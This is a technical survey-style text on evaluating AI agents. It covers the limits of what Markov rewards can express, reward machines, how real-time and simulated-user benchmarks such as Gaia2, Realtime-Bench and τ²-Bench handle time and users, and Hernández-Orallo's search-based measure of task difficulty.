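A badly chosen reward can add up to the wrong score, as in the maze, but for some tasks no choice of rewards is right. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, as in a standard MDP. They consider three ways to specify what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the histories that policies produce. For each, they prove that there are tasks no such reward can express.

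The main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In a practical version, an agent chooses password P or Q for each of two accounts, one after the other. The passwords must be different, and the state records only which account the agent is working on. Let a and b be the rewards for choosing P and Q for the first account, and c and d the corresponding rewards for the second.

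| Passwords | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | Yes | a + d |
| Q, then P | Yes | b + c |
| P, then P | No | a + c |
| Q, then Q | No | b + d |

The total rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. No values of a, b, c and d can make each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one, because the first sum would then have to be larger than the second. Giving less weight to the second reward doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d equally in both sums.

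The same thing happens on a grid if the robot may set off in any direction but must then keep to it. The state gives only the robot's cell, which doesn't show which way the robot went before. Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues picked acceptable policies at random in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, rewards could express only some of the resulting tasks. The proportion that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

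More tasks can be expressed as rewards if there is a tolerance that lets acceptable policies earn different totals. Suppose the rule is now that at least one account must have password P. A reward of 1 for each P gives the three acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, all higher than the unacceptable policy's 0. If the acceptable policies had to earn exactly the same total, a would have to equal b and c would have to equal d, so the unacceptable policy would earn that total too.

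Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with policies that differ from them in a single state, then solves the resulting inequalities. The method requires a complete description of a finite environment, which nobody has for a large software project. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So an evaluator can't assume that a scoring rule that works for one instance of a task will work for the others.

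An evaluator who only needs a score can avoid the password problem by comparing the two passwords at the end. The theorem doesn't apply to this score because it depends on the record of the whole trial. The theorem does apply when an evaluator awards points for each account separately and adds them up, so no such scheme can detect that the agent has used the same password twice.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples is harder for an evaluator to avoid. Two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches, and only one of them is acceptable. They earn the same reward, and a score can't distinguish them either, because the complete records of their trials are identical. To learn how an agent would behave after finding a customer's password, an evaluator needs an instance in which the agent finds one.

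### When a suitable reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals rewards can express. The hypothesis in the title, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including lotteries in which chance decides which history occurs. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility:

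- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A reward that depends on the whole history can express any goal that meets these four conditions. Each history has a value, and the reward for an event is how much the event changes that value. An evaluator who scores every trial and ranks agents by their average score meets all four conditions.

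A limit on average cost can lead to preferences that violate the independence axiom. Suppose a company wants as many bugs repaired as possible for an average of at most $1 per bug. Agent A repairs 60 percent of bugs at $1 each, and agent B repairs 80 percent at $1.50. B exceeds the limit, so the company prefers A. Now suppose half the bugs go to a cheap agent that repairs 40 percent at $0.40, and the rest go to A or B. With A, the pair repairs 50 percent at an average of $0.70. With B, it repairs 60 percent at $0.95, so the company now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a small MDP with a constraint. A limit on the cost of each trial doesn't cause this reversal, because it only affects how that trial ends.

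*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions also rule out goals involving things that can't be compared, or where no amount of one thing makes up for another. An evaluator has such a goal if they believe that no number of extra repairs makes up for leaking customers' data. One solution is to report repairs and leaks separately.

Rewards can also have several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the two accounts, one component could count uses of P and the other uses of Q, with a total of at least 1 required in each. The acceptable policies get 1 in both components, while the others get 2 in one and 0 in the other.

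For a single reward that doesn't depend on earlier history, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Putting the same event before two histories may shrink or remove the difference between them, but may not reverse which is better. The password task breaks this condition, because Q is the better choice for the second account if the first got P, but the worse choice if the first got Q. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions together are necessary and sufficient for such a reward.

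They also allow for a designer who sees more than the agent does, such as the hidden tests in SWE-bench, and whose preferences depend on those extra observations. An evaluator who runs the hidden tests at the end needs only the first four conditions. The fifth is necessary only for replacing the final score with a sum of points for individual steps.

### Giving the reward a memory

When a reward depends on what happened earlier, adding a small amount of memory is often enough to make the task fit. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and switches to "has coffee" when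 the robot picks some up. If the robot then reaches the office, it gets a reward of 1 and the trial ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the trial ends without a reward.

Entering the office earns a reward only if the robot has the coffee, so determining the reward requires both the robot's location and the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that treating each pair of location and machine state as one state gives an ordinary MDP. The password task needs a machine that records whether the first password was P or Q. The task of always moving in the same direction needs one that records which of the four directions the robot chose.

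A reward machine can't count without limit, because it has a fixed number of states. It can't check, for example, that a robot has visited the kitchen exactly as often as the office if the number of visits is unlimited. If a trial allows at most 100 visits, a large enough machine can keep count. A grader written as an ordinary program can count the visits in the record of the trial, so an evaluator who needs only a final score doesn't need a reward machine.

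Reward machines are more useful when the agent has to learn from rewards during the test. The evaluator could add a small reward for picking up the coffee, and the machine would give it to the robot only once. The extra reward can make the task easier to learn without changing how the final score is defined, so evaluators should report which rewards the agent received as well as how they scored it.

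## How do agent benchmarks represent time, users and other agents?

*System1-Arena* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for web browsing, customer support and coding stop the clock while the agent thinks. This suits the kernS repair, but an assistant that must order a taxi if nobody replies within three minutes has to be tested with the clock running. If a support agent's customer is holding the broken phone, the benchmark also has to let the customer act. Both features affect how hard the tasks are.

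### A phone that doesn't wait

*ARE* (2025) introduced Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform for building simulations that run independently of the agent, and Gaia2, a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone. The phone's twelve apps include email, chat, a calendar and taxis, and the agent has 101 tools for reading and changing their contents. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to message the colleagues they are meeting today and find out who is ordering the cab. If nobody has answered after three minutes, the agent must order one.

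*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes its environment as a Markov decision process whose state includes the apps, the clock and the queue of notifications. Simulated time also passes while the agent thinks. If the model takes 40 seconds to choose its next tool call, 40 seconds pass on the simulated phone, and an email may arrive in the meantime. The agent sees the notification at the start of its next step. Scenario writers schedule events either at a fixed time or at a set delay after another event. When the agent has nothing to do, it can call a tool that waits for a given time or for the next notification. The simulation then skips ahead, so waiting takes little computation, as with the sleep instruction in Hernández-Orallo's machines.

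The writers also listed the smallest set of changes that completes each scenario. The agent may read as much as it likes, but it passes only if it makes all the listed changes. Every change it makes, such as sending an email or booking a cab, must match one on the list and come after any changes it depends on. Where timing matters, the agent must act between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the due time, so a cab order due at 3:00 counts if the agent places it between 2:55 and 3:25. This procedure agreed with human graders on 98 percent of 450 hand-graded trials.

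Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times. The table compares Execution scenarios, which require a long series of changes, with Time scenarios, which require action at the right moment.

| Model | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |

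GPT-5 did better on Execution but worse on Time as it reasoned more. When Froger and colleagues repeated the Time scenarios with thinking set to take no simulated time, GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0 to 34.4 percent and overtook Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. Delay therefore accounts for a large part of the difficulty, but both models still failed most of the scenarios when thinking caused no delay.

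Finishing sooner doesn't always help either. When Froger and colleagues tried a scaffold that could make several tool calls at once, GPT-5 with low reasoning finished the Time scenarios 207 seconds sooner on average, but its success rate fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percent.

These results are for models from 2025, and there is no current official ranking, since the latest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026 was from September 2025. Newer scores will need careful reading because developers have begun to train models on the public scenarios. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trained on some of these scenarios and tested on others, but both sets use the same apps and tools.

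### Three clocks

More recent models have the same trouble with environments that change while they decide. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction, and 20 games, such as Snake. Seats sell out and obstacles move whether or not the agent acts. If the agent sees the screen at time t and takes Δt to decide, its action takes effect at t + Δt, when the situation may have changed. The evaluator checks the final state, for example whether the agent bought the ticket before the countdown ended.

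Tang and colleagues set Δt in three ways. On the wall clock, it is the model's actual response time. On the paused clock, it is zero. On the token clock, it depends on how much the model writes, including its reasoning. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 64 tokens count as one second, so a decision that takes 640 tokens arrives ten seconds late. With reasoning effort set to high, two of the models did as follows:

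| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 70% |
| Token | 30% | 34% |
| Wall | 14% | 24% |

The highest success rate on the wall clock was 44 percent. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 36 percent of the tasks in all three trials.

On the paused clock, higher reasoning effort helped all six models that Tang and colleagues compared. On the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44 to 30 percent but raised Kimi K3's from 24 to 36 percent. Models often fail to fit their thinking to the time available. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit, then kept rechecking coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed.

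In Tang and colleagues' study, the games were easier than the web tasks for people but harder for agents. The human participants succeeded in 72 percent of their attempts at the games, compared with 31.7 percent for the best agent. On the web tasks, they succeeded in only 7.3 percent of attempts, compared with 52.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although the designers had meant every task to be feasible for people. Tang and colleagues think the participants needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules.

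Running a task in real time can also reverse the ranking of two models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate benchmark with almost the same name, RealtimeBench, built from six types of video game. The last command stays in force while the agent thinks, so Mario, for example, keeps running towards an enemy. GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, beat a fast decision model called Jev in five of the six types when the games were paused. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Jev responds in about half a second, but its low score shows that responding quickly isn't enough to do well.

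The choice of clock depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing an agent for live auctions needs the wall clock, because its agent will face real delays. But wall-clock time also depends on server speed, so the same model faces a harder task on a slower server. Gaia2 deals with outages and rate limits by pausing the simulation during each response, then moving the clock forward by the time the response took.

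The token clock gives the same result on any hardware, and *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) uses one to train agents under time pressure. However, the token clock counts the same time per token for a small, fast model as for a large, slow one. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, models built for live interaction ranked lower on the token clock than on the wall clock, because the token clock doesn't measure their speed.

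### A customer who shares the controls

Other benchmarks are also turn-based but add a simulated user. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates technical support for mobile phones, with a language model playing the customer. It describes the task as a decentralised partially observed Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which extends the POMDP to several players. Each player has its own actions and observations, the next state depends on what they all do, and they share one reward.

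In Barres and colleagues' benchmark, the state consists of the company's records, the customer's phone and the conversation history. The agent can read and change the records, and the customer can read and change the phone's settings. If mobile data has stopped working, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and then persuade the customer to turn off airplane mode. The benchmark also includes a set of messages that the two can exchange, and instructions that describe the customer's problem and the company's policy. Only one of them acts per turn, so nothing changes while the agent thinks. Barres and colleagues designed the customer to use the phone only when the agent asks, so the agent has to plan the whole repair.

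A program builds the tasks by combining faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the actions that repair it and a test of the final state. This produces 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The agent succeeds if the final state passes the tests, for instance if the phone has a working connection, regardless of how well it handled the conversation.

Barres and colleagues also gave agents the same tasks without a customer. The agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. When it had to work through the customer instead, success fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1, to 34 percent, and by 25 points for o4-mini, to 42 percent. The drop comes both from having to give instructions and from having more to find out, since the written summary included the criteria for success.

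In a third version, the agent received the full list of necessary actions but still had to guide the customer through some of them. Both models did better than in the normal version, which shows that working out the repair was also part of the difficulty. Agents also tended to do better when the customer was a patient office administrator than when the customer was an anxious retired librarian who found technical terms baffling.

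The best agents now solve almost all of these tasks. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed a top score of 99.1 percent, equivalent to 113 of the 114 tasks. Working without the customer could raise that score by at most 0.9 points. The benchmark's airline tasks, in which the customer can only talk, now look harder. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page listed a top score of 80 percent on 20 November 2026. In 2025 the phone tasks were harder for GPT-4.1, which solved 34 percent of them and 56 percent of the airline tasks.

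Because the agent and user take turns, responding slowly doesn't lower these scores. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that on its successor, τ³-bench, some models take nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy.

A spoken version, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), replaces turns with 200-millisecond slices, and both sides can speak in any slice. The customer may interrupt, cough or talk to someone else in the room. The evaluator still checks the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. GPT-5 solved 85 percent of the tasks in text. The voice agents tested in early 2026 solved 31 to 51 percent with clear audio, and 26 to 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

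### When the simulated user is at fault

A simulated customer can make a task impossible by losing track of its goal. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations and mark these fatal errors, which appeared in 13 of 100 airline conversations, 6 of 50 retail ones and 3 of 50 phone-support ones. They attribute the lower rate in phone support to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and determines what they see. If airline customers still made fatal errors at the 2025 rate, even a perfect agent would score about 87 percent. Simulated customers may therefore account for part of the gap between today's best score of 80 percent and a perfect score.

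*UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the model simulating the user. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In 24.4 percent of the trials where the agent succeeded, the simulated user failed a separate check of its behaviour. The most common fault was giving information away too early, which made only a 4-point difference to the agent's success rate, compared with 52 points when the user strayed from its goal. An evaluator who looks only at the agent's score would therefore miss most of these early disclosures.

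Published scores can also come from tests with different simulated users. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and a later version of the benchmark with more than 75 task corrections. A difference between two such scores can't be attributed to the agents alone.

Similar problems arise when the other party is an agent. In one part of Gaia2, agents replace some of the apps, and the main agent must send them requests instead of using the apps directly. Teams solved 8.5 percent of the scenarios with Llama 4 Maverick in every role, 29.3 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet in every role, and 16 to 18 percent with a mix of the two. So a score for the main agent means little unless the evaluator also says which model runs the other agents. In a contest between agents, such as the real-time games in *Beyond Scaling* (2026), the opponent largely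 determines how hard a match is.

### Repeated trials and fixed schedules

Evaluators account for chance by repeating trials. Barres and colleagues ran each task four times and reported how often an agent succeeded in all of them. This reveals inconsistency, but not whether the agent or the simulated customer caused it. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the simulated customer makes an error that causes the task to fail in 6 percent of conversations. The agent will succeed in 94 percent of single trials, but it will succeed in all four trials only 78 percent of the time. If the customer's error rate is 13 percent, this falls to 57 percent.

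More trials also can't correct a bias that they all share. If an agent scores 0.64 with one simulated user and 0.80 with another, a thousand trials with the first will only measure the 0.64 more precisely. The evaluator has to change the user to discover the difference. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated user with people on 165 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, keeping the agent and the scoring the same. Testing with people is a more direct check than trying another simulated user, since two simulated users may agree with each other and still behave unlike real customers.

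A fixed schedule of events removes another source of chance, because every agent gets the same email at the same moment. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much variation remains by running 50 Gaia2 scenarios seven times on each of three versions of the software, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. Every scheduled event arrived on time, but two runs of the same scenario still ended differently fairly often, and about as often within one version as between versions. The remaining variation probably comes from the agent's partly random choices and response times, and perhaps from the language model that helps with grading.

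The same schedule can also give two agents different tasks. When an email arrives after 60 seconds, a fast agent may have finished while a slow one is still searching. Evaluators can avoid this by making events depend on the agent's progress. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a test of voice agents, bases the timing of the user's interruptions on what the agent's tools are doing and how much of its speech has played. In Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios, a friend's reply arrives only after the agent has reported to the user, however long that took. GPT-5 with high reasoning solved 40.4 percent of these scenarios but none of the Time scenarios.

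Triggering events only after the agent takes certain actions makes it easier to compare how well agents handle an interruption, but it hides the disadvantages of being slow. Many real jobs include both this kind of event and events that happen at fixed times. For example, a friend can't answer a message before the agent has sent it, but a ticket sale closes at the same moment for everyone.

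## Can difficulty be defined as the effort of finding a solution?

In *Stochastic Tasks* (2015), Hernández-Orallo defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computing steps it takes to find an acceptable policy and confirm that it works. A programmer, a learner or evolution may carry out the search. The definition depends on the possible policies rather than on the results of any group of agents, so in principle one number could describe a task's difficulty for dolphins, people and language models.

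### Acceptable policies

The tolerance ε is how far a policy's expected score can fall below the best score and still count as solving the task. If the best score is 1, a policy is acceptable when its expected score is at least 1 − ε.

The choice of tolerance matters a great deal when the task is to pick the panel with fewer dots. Hernández-Orallo tried several versions of the policy that compares random points on the two panels instead of counting the dots. The table also includes two simple policies for comparison.

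| Policy | Expected score | Smallest tolerance that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the dots | 1 | 0 |
| Check 100 points per panel | 0.8675 | 0.1325 |
| Check 50 points | 0.8495 | 0.1505 |
| Check 10 points | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| Check 1 point | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| Always pick the left panel | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difficulty of the task can't be stated without first choosing a tolerance. The 80 percent pass mark used in many animal studies corresponds to a tolerance of 0.2, for which checking 50 points is enough. With a tolerance of 0.3, 10 points are enough, and with 0.5 the agent doesn't need to look at the panels at all. With a tolerance of 0.1, even 100 points are too few, and the agent needs a better method, such as counting.

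Because the expected score is an average, an acceptable policy can fail completely on some kinds of instance. For example, the two panels differ by a single dot in one pair out of eight, so a policy that always failed on those pairs and succeeded on all others would score 0.875, well above the pass mark. Hernández-Orallo notes that an evaluator could replace the average with another statistic, which would make sense if rare failures had serious consequences.

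### The shortest policy that works

We can then write each policy as a program in a fixed language and measure its length L in bits. This idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a typical sequence of a million random digits has no program much shorter than itself. Hernández-Orallo applies this idea to tasks by using the length of the shortest acceptable policy as a first measure of difficulty. The measure uses the length of the policy rather than the instructions because two tasks with similar instructions may require very different policies.

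Length alone is a poor measure because it ignores running time. The shortest program for adding two numbers may count up from the first number one step at a time, and the shortest sudoku solver may try every possible grid. In the dot task, a policy that checks a billion points is hardly longer than one that checks a hundred. No general method can calculate the shortest length either, because a shorter program may still be running after a billion steps, and no method can always tell whether it will finish.

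Hernández-Orallo therefore adds the logarithm of the running time. If a policy has length L and uses S computing steps per trial on average, its cost is

L + log₂ S.

A policy's effort is the length of its program in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so one more bit of length adds as much as doubling the running time. The lowest effort among the acceptable policies is a version of Kt, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced for texts. For example, adding two numbers might take a million steps by counting up and 60 steps by the column method that children learn at school. The logarithms are about 20 and 6, so the column method requires less effort as long as its program is less than 14 bits longer.

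### Levin's universal search

This exchange rate between length and time comes from a procedure that Levin described in 1973. His universal search finds a program that solves a problem without prior information about the program, provided that proposed solutions can be checked. It works in phases. In phase i, it runs each program of up to i bits for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is the program's length in bits. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. In phase 11, these allowances double and the 11-bit programs get their first step. The search ends when a program produces a solution that passes the check.

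Suppose the first program to succeed is 10 bits long and takes 200 steps, including the check. Phase 17 allows it only 128 steps, so it succeeds in phase 18, which allows 256. No program is the beginning of another, so the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs is at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and the first 18 phases together take fewer than 2^19, or 524,288.

That is less than three times 2^10 × 200 = 204,800. In general, the search takes roughly 2^L times S, the running time of the program it finds, and the base-2 logarithm of this product is L + log₂ S. The factor 2^L appears because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, and the search has no basis for trying one before another.

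An agent with enough trials can carry out such a search during the test itself, which creates a problem if the number of trials is unlimited. The policy "try every program, then keep using the best one" does badly at first, but its early failures and enormous early effort don't affect an average over infinitely many trials. This policy would then be acceptable for nearly every solvable task, and the difficulty of any such task could not exceed the policy's effort. Hernández-Orallo avoids this by including the trials in the effort of the search.

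### Confirming that a policy works

Levin's search assumes that checking is quick. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that the search is effective only under this condition and that some problems, including reinforcement learning, don't fit it. When chance affects the score, one trial can't show that a policy is acceptable. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials B that it takes to confirm a policy as

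B = z² × variance / margin².

The variance measures how much the policy's score changes from trial to trial. The margin is the distance between its expected score and the pass mark. The number z depends on how confident the evaluator wants to be, and is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence.

In the dot task with a pass mark of 0.8, the policy that checks 100 points has a variance of 0.8675 × 0.1325 = 0.115 and a margin of 0.0675, so confirming it takes about 97 trials. The policy that checks 50 points scores closer to the pass mark, so confirming it takes about 200. Each of those trials takes about half as long, so the total effort is almost the same, at about 10,000 points per panel compared with 9,700. If the evaluator raised the pass mark to 0.85, the 50-point policy would narrowly fail, and confirming the 100-point policy would take about 1,440 trials.

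Variance matters as much as the margin. Suppose two policies have an expected score of 0.5 and the pass mark is 0.45. A policy that scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability needs about 384 trials, while one that scores either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability needs about 15.

During a real search, nobody knows a policy's true average or variance, so Hernández-Orallo's procedure estimates both after every trial. It starts with two invented results, a 0 and a 1, so that a lucky first trial can't end the test. It stops once it has run as many trials as the formula requires for the current estimates, and then accepts or rejects the policy. The search tests so many programs that some bad ones will pass by luck, so any policy that passes has to go through extra trials, for instance 30.

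Hernández-Orallo proves that this search always ends if the tolerance is above zero, some policy achieves the best possible score, and the evaluator knows that score. The evaluator needs to know it because it may be below 1. If it is 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.15, the pass mark should be 0.75. An evaluator who assumed a best score of 1 and set the pass mark above 0.9 could search forever.

### The full formula

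The difficulty of a task is the lowest value, among acceptable policies, of

L + log₂ S + log₂ B.

Hernández-Orallo gives hypothetical examples with a pass mark of 0.5. In one, the best policy is 10 bits long, takes 200 steps per trial and always scores 1. Confirming it takes 4 trials, so the difficulty is 10 + log₂(200 × 4) = 19.6 bits, or about 820,000 steps of search. In another, the best policy has the same length and running time but always scores 0.51. Confirming it takes 93 trials, so the difficulty is 10 + log₂(200 × 93) = 24.2 bits, or about 19 million steps. Although neither policy's score varies, the procedure can't stop until the real results outweigh the two invented ones, which takes more trials when the score is close to the pass mark.

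A shorter policy isn't always easier to find. Among policies that always score 0.51, finding one with 7 bits and 20 steps takes an effort of 7 + log₂(20 × 93) = 17.9 bits, while finding one with 5 bits and 100 steps takes 18.2 bits, because the shorter policy takes five times as long to run.

These numbers form an interval scale, because one more bit always means twice as much search. They also fit Bercovich's view that waiting for a program to compile isn't real difficulty, since a policy uses no steps while it sleeps. Doing a thousand times as much computing adds only about 10 bits of difficulty, the same as making the policy's program 10 bits longer.

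The verification term can add a lot of difficulty to a task that any policy solves. Hernández-Orallo describes a task that gives 0 or 0.6 at random, whatever the agent does. Every policy has an expected score of 0.3, so every policy is acceptable if the pass mark is 0.29999999. Yet the formula requires about 3.5 quadrillion trials to verify a policy, which adds more than 51 bits to the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo replies that a searcher wouldn't know that all policies are equally good and would have to run the trials anyway. That may be so, but those 51 bits measure how hard it is to prove that a policy is acceptable, even though every policy is.

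### Whose programming language?

A policy's length, like its running time, depends on the machine and its programming language. If one machine has a built-in instruction for counting dots, the counting policy takes a few bits on that machine and perhaps hundreds on one without it.

The standard reply is a theorem that changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run programs written for the other. Adding the interpreter to a program makes it run on the other machine, so the shortest program can't grow by more than the interpreter's length. But an interpreter may be thousands of bits long, while two tasks may differ in difficulty by only 10 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out the two machines ranking the tasks in opposite orders.

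*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends a related theory of prediction by arguing that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences of data. This defence works less well for comparing difficulties. If two policies are about 100,000 bits long, a 1,000-bit interpreter changes each length by at most 1 percent, but it can still reverse which policy is longer if their lengths differ by 50 bits.

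Choosing a "natural" machine would solve the problem if people could agree on what makes a machine natural. One suggestion is to allow only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone still has to choose the reference machine. That choice can have large effects. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's results over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. It shows that the measure is entirely subjective, since it depends on the machine that defines simplicity.

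*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a practical solution in which everyone agrees on one minimal machine, and people who prefer another language include an interpreter for that language in their stated background knowledge. The paper argues that the exact choice of machine then matters little. This agreement would be useful because two evaluators would get the same number for the same task, but it wouldn't show that tasks with higher numbers are harder for any real agent.

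Appealing to ideal theories raises a second problem. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders of the theory can't answer two objections at once. The first is that the predictions depend on the choice of language, and defenders reply that they agree in the long run whichever language is used. The second is that nobody can compute the ideal predictions, and defenders reply by offering approximations. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour. Hernández-Orallo's measure handles the objection about computability better, because it counts running time and a search for an acceptable policy can finish, but it still faces the objection about language.

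### When nobody knows the best policy

Hernández-Orallo says that the hardest part of estimating a task's difficulty is finding the best policy. A known acceptable policy gives only an upper limit on the difficulty, since someone may later find a shorter or faster one. Running Levin's search to find the best policy is infeasible for most real tasks. If the shortest acceptable program for repairing bugs were only 1,000 bits long, about the size of 125 characters of text, the search would take at least 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits.

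One way around this is to build tasks whose search effort is known in advance. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) does so with hashes, which are codes computed from a text that give no clue to what the text was. In the easiest tier, the agent might have to list all the models that Google has published on the website Hugging Face and find the one whose name produces a given hash. It has to check the names one by one, so an agent that can check T of N names succeeds with probability T/N. The next tier requires seven such searches, and an agent that can check half the names in each would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

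These tasks give the evaluator precise control over only one part of the formula, the running time S. The policy "list everything and check each item" is short and works for every list, so a longer list increases S but does not change L. The easiest tier therefore measures whether an agent will carry out a tedious method completely, which is useful to know but is only weak evidence of how well it finds new methods.

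Another approach is to estimate effort from the structure of a question. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), which builds questions for agents that search the web, defines difficulty as the smallest expected number of searches in a successful run. The solver is assumed to have no special knowledge of the question and may answer only when it has found evidence that identifies the answer. The paper notes that a low number shows only that a short route exists, and that an agent may need many more searches to discover it.

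Counting only successful runs can make a task look much easier than it is. Suppose a solver that chooses its searches partly at random finds the answer in three searches, but only in one run out of a thousand. Counting only successful runs gives an effort of 3. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, instead divide the length of a successful run by its probability, which gives 3,000. They illustrate this with a search for a secret string of n bits. A program that guesses the first k bits and tries every possibility for the rest finishes sooner, but it guesses correctly only once in 2^k runs. The time saved and the lower chance of success cancel out, so guessing doesn't make the task any easier by this measure.

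### When many policies work

Hernández-Orallo's formula counts only the best policy, although a task with many good policies should be easier to solve than a task with one. Suppose every policy is 20 bits long and takes the same time to run. A searcher may have to try about a million policies if only one is acceptable, but a searcher who picks at random will need about a thousand attempts on average if a thousand are acceptable. The formula gives both tasks the same difficulty.

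Achille and Soatto show how to include all the successful routes. The agent has a time limit t and starts again whenever it reaches the limit. Dividing t by the probability of success within it gives the expected total effort, and the difficulty is the smallest value over all time limits. If an agent succeeds 2 percent of the time within 10 steps and 50 percent of the time within 100 steps, the expected effort is 500 steps with the shorter limit and 200 with the longer one. The best limit is usually unknown, but a standard schedule of short and long attempts comes close to the minimum effort, within a factor that grows with the logarithm of that effort.

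A mathematical result also suggests that the omission often matters less than it seems. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) proves that the chance of a randomly chosen program producing at least one member of a set of texts is close to the chance of it producing the set's likeliest member, unless the set contains a lot of information about which programs eventually stop. Such sets are unlikely to arise in practice. So if a task has very many acceptable policies, at least one of them should have a short program. However, the theorem ignores running time, and the short program may take far too long to be useful.

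Hernández-Orallo's earlier paper, *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013), runs a population of policies in simple artificial worlds and examines how their results vary with their complexity. The later formula produces a single number, which leaves out this information. Hernández-Orallo concedes that combining more policies would make the measure more robust, but it would also make the difficulty of combined tasks harder to analyse.

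### Agents that already know something

Programmers and language models have both been exposed to a lot of code, so when they repair a bug, they produce some repairs much sooner than others. A measure that assumes they start by considering all possible programs can therefore greatly overstate the effort a task requires of them.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this theory, addressed this with his "conceptual jump size", which is the running time of a solution divided by the probability that the searcher assigns to it beforehand. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) explains that Levin's search finishes within twice that time if it divides its steps among programs in proportion to those probabilities. Without any prior knowledge, a program of L bits has probability 2^(−L), which gives the familiar product 2^L × S, where S is the running time. A searcher who already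 knows useful concepts assigns higher probabilities to the programs that use them. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) describes the jump as growing exponentially with the information in a new concept that the searcher doesn't already have.

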